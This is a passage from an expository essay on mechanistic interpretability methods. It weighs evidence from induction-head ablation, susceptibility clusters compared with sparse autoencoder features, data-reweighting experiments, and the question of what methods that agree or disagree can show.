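Researchers came to accept induction heads through several kinds of evidence. Elhage and colleagues worked out from the weights of small attention-only models how two heads could copy a repeated token. Olsson and colleagues then tested whether such heads explain why models predict better with more context. Besides studying the timing described earlier, they changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token, which allows even a one-layer model to form induction heads. The abrupt improvement then appeared in one-layer models too, and came earlier in deeper ones. Ablating induction heads in small models also removed much of the benefit of context.

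| Evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| The heads form when the use of context improves | Something else that changes at that moment causes both |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | The change also helps other mechanisms that use the previous token |
| Ablating the heads removes much of the benefit | The replacement value disturbs later layers |
| The weights fit the proposed algorithm | The heads could run the algorithm but do something else on ordinary text |

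An error that produced one of these results would probably not produce the others, so their agreement is strong evidence. Ablation is one of four lines of evidence, and without it the case would be weaker but wouldn't disappear. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mostly correlational evidence and made correspondingly weaker claims.

### Susceptibility clusters and sparse autoencoder features

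Gordon and colleagues looked for agreement between two unsupervised methods of finding patterns by comparing their 510 susceptibility clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoders in this comparison turn the 512 numbers of Pythia-70M's shared state into 32,768 features at each of three layers. Because they learn from activations and involve no changes to the model's weights, they have little in common with susceptibilities.

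The rule for a match was as follows:

1. Take up to 30 examples from a cluster, each consisting of a token and up to 30 tokens of text on either side.
2. Count a feature as active on an example if its value at that token is at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its values in that stretch of text.
3. Call the feature a match if it is active on at least 80% of the examples.

By this rule, 259 clusters (50.8%) had a matching feature. For example, one feature was active on 90% of the examples in a cluster of "True" and "False" answers to mathematics problems, and on 0.2% of examples from other clusters. Nearly all matching features were active on less than 5% of examples from other clusters.

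Chance can't explain these matches, because a feature unrelated to a cluster would pass the second step in about one of ten examples, and it needs 24 passes out of 30. A more serious possibility is that both methods detect only which token is present, not how the model handles it. A feature that responds to every opening bracket would match a cluster of opening brackets in function calls, and its rate in other clusters would still be low because few of them contain brackets. Ruling this out would require the match rate for groups formed more simply, such as all occurrences of one token.

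Gordon and colleagues had to use features from Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M, the model in which they found the clusters. This strengthens the worry about shared causes, because both models learned from the same text and both methods might recover patterns in it that any model would pick up. One control partly addresses this worry. When they replaced the sampler's draws with plain random noise around the trained weights, they found only 288 clusters, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate ones. The original clusters therefore depend on how this model's loss behaves as well as on the tokens.

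The unmatched half isn't necessarily a failure, because several features usually respond to one token, while the clustering assigns each token to at most one cluster. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. The rate could also change with the size of the autoencoder. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment in which about a third of the features of a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Neither the clustering nor the autoencoder replaces an activation inside the model, so their agreement has little bearing on a dispute between susceptibilities and patching.

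### Retraining the model on different data

If susceptibilities measure how a network responds to its data, they should also predict what happens when somebody changes the data and trains again. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet tested this. Let μ stand for averages that describe the network's internal structure, such as the component loss changes from which susceptibilities are computed, and h for the weights given to different kinds of data. For small changes,

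dμ = χ dh,

where χ is the matrix of susceptibilities. If giving some text 1% more weight raises an average by 0.02, then χ is 2, and lowering the average by 0.1 takes 5% less weight. With many averages and many kinds of data, a generalised inverse of the matrix takes the place of division and gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect.

Their first target was the induction circuit in the two-layer attention-only model. They scored tokens on the second principal component of the susceptibilities, then retrained the model with a different loss weight on the tokens that scored as most induction-like. At a weight of 0, predicting those tokens correctly doesn't lower the loss. They trained four models at each of four weights.

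| Weight on induction-like tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Induction heads almost entirely fail to form |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Induction heads form earlier |
| 4 | Induction heads form earlier, often three of them |

The outcome measure was the attention scores of induction and previous-token heads, not ablation. The retrained models' susceptibilities also changed. When the weight was 0, the susceptibilities for induction patterns were about a tenth as large as after ordinary training.

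The result is as hoped, but it isn't a severe test of susceptibilities. A researcher could have chosen many of the same tokens by searching the text for repeated pairs, and it is unsurprising that a model doesn't learn to predict repetitions when training doesn't reward it for doing so.

The second experiment is harder to explain that way. Wang and Murfet used small transformers that classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data leaves out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order, so two rules fit the data perfectly. *Nested* accepts only correctly nested strings, and *Equal-Count* accepts any string with equal numbers of each parenthesis. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned. A model that follows Nested rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that follows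 Equal-Count accepts them and scores close to 0.

The method relies on Bayesian learning's preference for the solution with the lower learning coefficient. When two solutions have the same loss, the odds are roughly n to the power of the difference between their coefficients, where n is the number of training examples. A difference of 0.5 with 10,000 examples would give odds of 100 to 1. (That ordinary training follows these odds is a hypothesis.) Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings whose extra weight would raise the coefficient of one solution more than that of the other. Across 30 trained models they found two types:

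- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They should raise the coefficient of Nested.
- "Almost equal" strings have two parentheses too many of one kind and spend much of their length with more closing than opening ones. They should raise the coefficient of Equal-Count.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so the added examples don't tell the model directly which rule to prefer. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new models on each version of the data:

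| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, but only the first came with the predicted change in coefficients. Adding "almost nested" strings raised the coefficients of models that follow Nested and left the others nearly unchanged. Adding "almost equal" strings should have raised the coefficient of Equal-Count, but it lowered the coefficients of all the models, especially those that follow Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a formula that holds only for small changes. The second shift therefore supports the theory less strongly than the accuracy alone suggests.

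In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) scaled the approach up to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and such models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted ones. After the team reweighted the training examples, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer did. Overall accuracy barely changed. These results measure behaviour, and the study doesn't identify an internal circuit.

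Retraining tests what causes a mechanism to form, not which part of a finished model runs it. In the imagined dispute over whether head 3 or heads 6 and 7 do the copying, both sides would expect induction to disappear from a model trained with no reward for it. The retrained model is also a different network and may place the circuit in other heads. The reward-model study is consistent with this, since the weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model also worked for the 2- and 27-billion-parameter models in the same family. Wang, Donoway and Murfet take this as a sign that the weights reflect something about the data and not just one model.

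### Agreement from a shared blind spot

The most damaging objection to the convergence position is that two methods can agree because both miss the same thing. Suppose two components with strengths a and b produce the output

f = min(a + b, 1),

and both strengths are 1 after training.

| Change | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weaken one slightly | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
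| Halve both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier example with f = a + b − ab, small changes and single removals give the same wrong result, that neither component matters. In that example, weakening both components to 0.9 lowers the output to 0.99, so a sensitive enough measurement of the pair would reveal the redundancy. The redundancy is harder to detect here because small changes to both components at once also have no effect, and a researcher has to reduce the total by more than half to see one.

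Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the general problem using two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up all suggest that they are the same. Only a magnet reveals the difference, so more agreement among the other three tests would not help to detect it.

The reply is to choose methods by their assumptions, not by their names. Lin and Liu list what activation patching usually takes for granted, including that the patched components account for all the causal routes and that the patch doesn't activate dormant ones. We can put such assumptions next to those of susceptibilities:

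| Assumption | Single-head patching or ablation | Single-head susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one head at a time reveals its role | Yes | Yes |
| The changed network doesn't use routes that are normally inactive | Yes | Yes |
| The replacement value is suitable | Yes | No |
| The sampler stays near the trained weights | No | Yes |

Agreement between the two methods protects against a bad replacement value or a bad sampler, but not against redundancy. To check for redundancy, researchers need to remove groups of heads, as Ji and colleagues did with the eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B. These checks are incomplete, because researchers can't list assumptions they haven't noticed.

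### Whether ablation is still the judge

Ablation helped establish the induction labels that susceptibilities later reproduced. A critic can therefore argue that the convergence position still privileges ablation, because it counts susceptibilities as a second source of evidence only after they have been validated against ablation.

This is partly true. If ablation had mislabelled a head, a susceptibility that reproduced the error would have looked like a success. The two methods' agreement on the known heads also doesn't justify siding with susceptibilities when the methods conflict, because that agreement supports susceptibilities only if we trust ablation.

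But using one method to check another doesn't make the first the permanent standard. People first trusted thermometers partly because they agreed with the sense of touch, and later used them to show that touch is unreliable. This works when the early comparison covers easy cases and the new instrument then does well in ways that the old one didn't guarantee. The induction labels rest on attention scores and analysis of the weights as well as on ablation. The bracket experiment in *Patterning* doesn't depend on ablation labels, because the strings left out of training show which rule a model follows. However, it used susceptibilities of the whole model, so it supports the theory behind them more than their ability to pick out single heads. The evidence for that ability still depends partly on ablation.

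### What to do when the methods disagree

Another complaint is that the convergence position doesn't help researchers when methods disagree, which is when they want a ground truth. If two independent methods are each right 80% of the time and give opposite answers, each answer has a probability of 0.5, the same as before the measurements.

Further measurements can break the tie. A third independent method with the same success rate would bring the probability of the answer it supports back to 0.8. A variant of one of the first two methods would add much less evidence. A simple majority vote among methods is therefore a bad rule, because three kinds of ablation that disagree with one kind of susceptibility may provide little more evidence than a single kind of ablation would.

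Comparing a larger set of measures can also show which one disagrees with the rest, without treating any of them as the standard. Few if any AI benchmarks have been properly validated, so Desai and colleagues compared each one with groups of others. The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias, but models' rankings on its accuracy score correlated more with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. That is a good reason to suspect that the accuracy score reflects reasoning. It isn't proof, because the measure that disagrees could be the only good one if the others share a mistake.

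The convergence position implies that researchers should suspend judgement when no further method is available. That seems right for a scientific claim, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide now whether to rely on an explanation. They could give more weight to the method with the better record on planted mechanisms, though this would depart from the strict view that no method is privileged.

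### Methods that measure different constructs

Low agreement may also mean that the methods measure different things. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks often correlated only weakly with others that were meant to measure the same concept. The benchmarks could be bad, or their makers could mean different things by the same word. Baker and colleagues counted the near-zero correlation between susceptibilities and ablation effects in favour of susceptibilities, in effect claiming discriminant validity. But discriminant validity requires a low correlation with measures of different things. If susceptibilities and ablation effects are both supposed to measure a head's role in predicting a token, the low correlation is evidence against convergent validity.

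Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the estimand, the exact quantity a method targets, before interpreting its result. Ablation and susceptibility have different estimands, so researchers checking for convergence should compare the claims the two methods support rather than their raw numbers.

This lets a researcher decide, after seeing a correlation, whether it should have been high or low. Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule that would help. Researchers who make a causal claim should say so, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if the assumptions fail. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification," means that a good score on a check doesn't by itself show that the proposed mechanism is the cause. Agreement between methods is one such check, and it needs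 the further assumption that the methods don't fail together.

Their evidence that the field lacks this habit is suggestive but limited. One of them read ten papers and found no section on such assumptions. In a second audit, of 30 papers, two coders also found no such section, and between 19 and 26 papers used a validation result as causal support, depending on how strictly the coders' disagreements are resolved. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section wouldn't appear. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supports.

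Researchers who want to show that susceptibilities and ablation agree about induction could predict in advance that, across heads, susceptibilities on repeated sequences will correlate more strongly with ablation effects on repeated sequences than with ablation effects on brackets. If the two correlations were equal, the claim would fail even if both were high.
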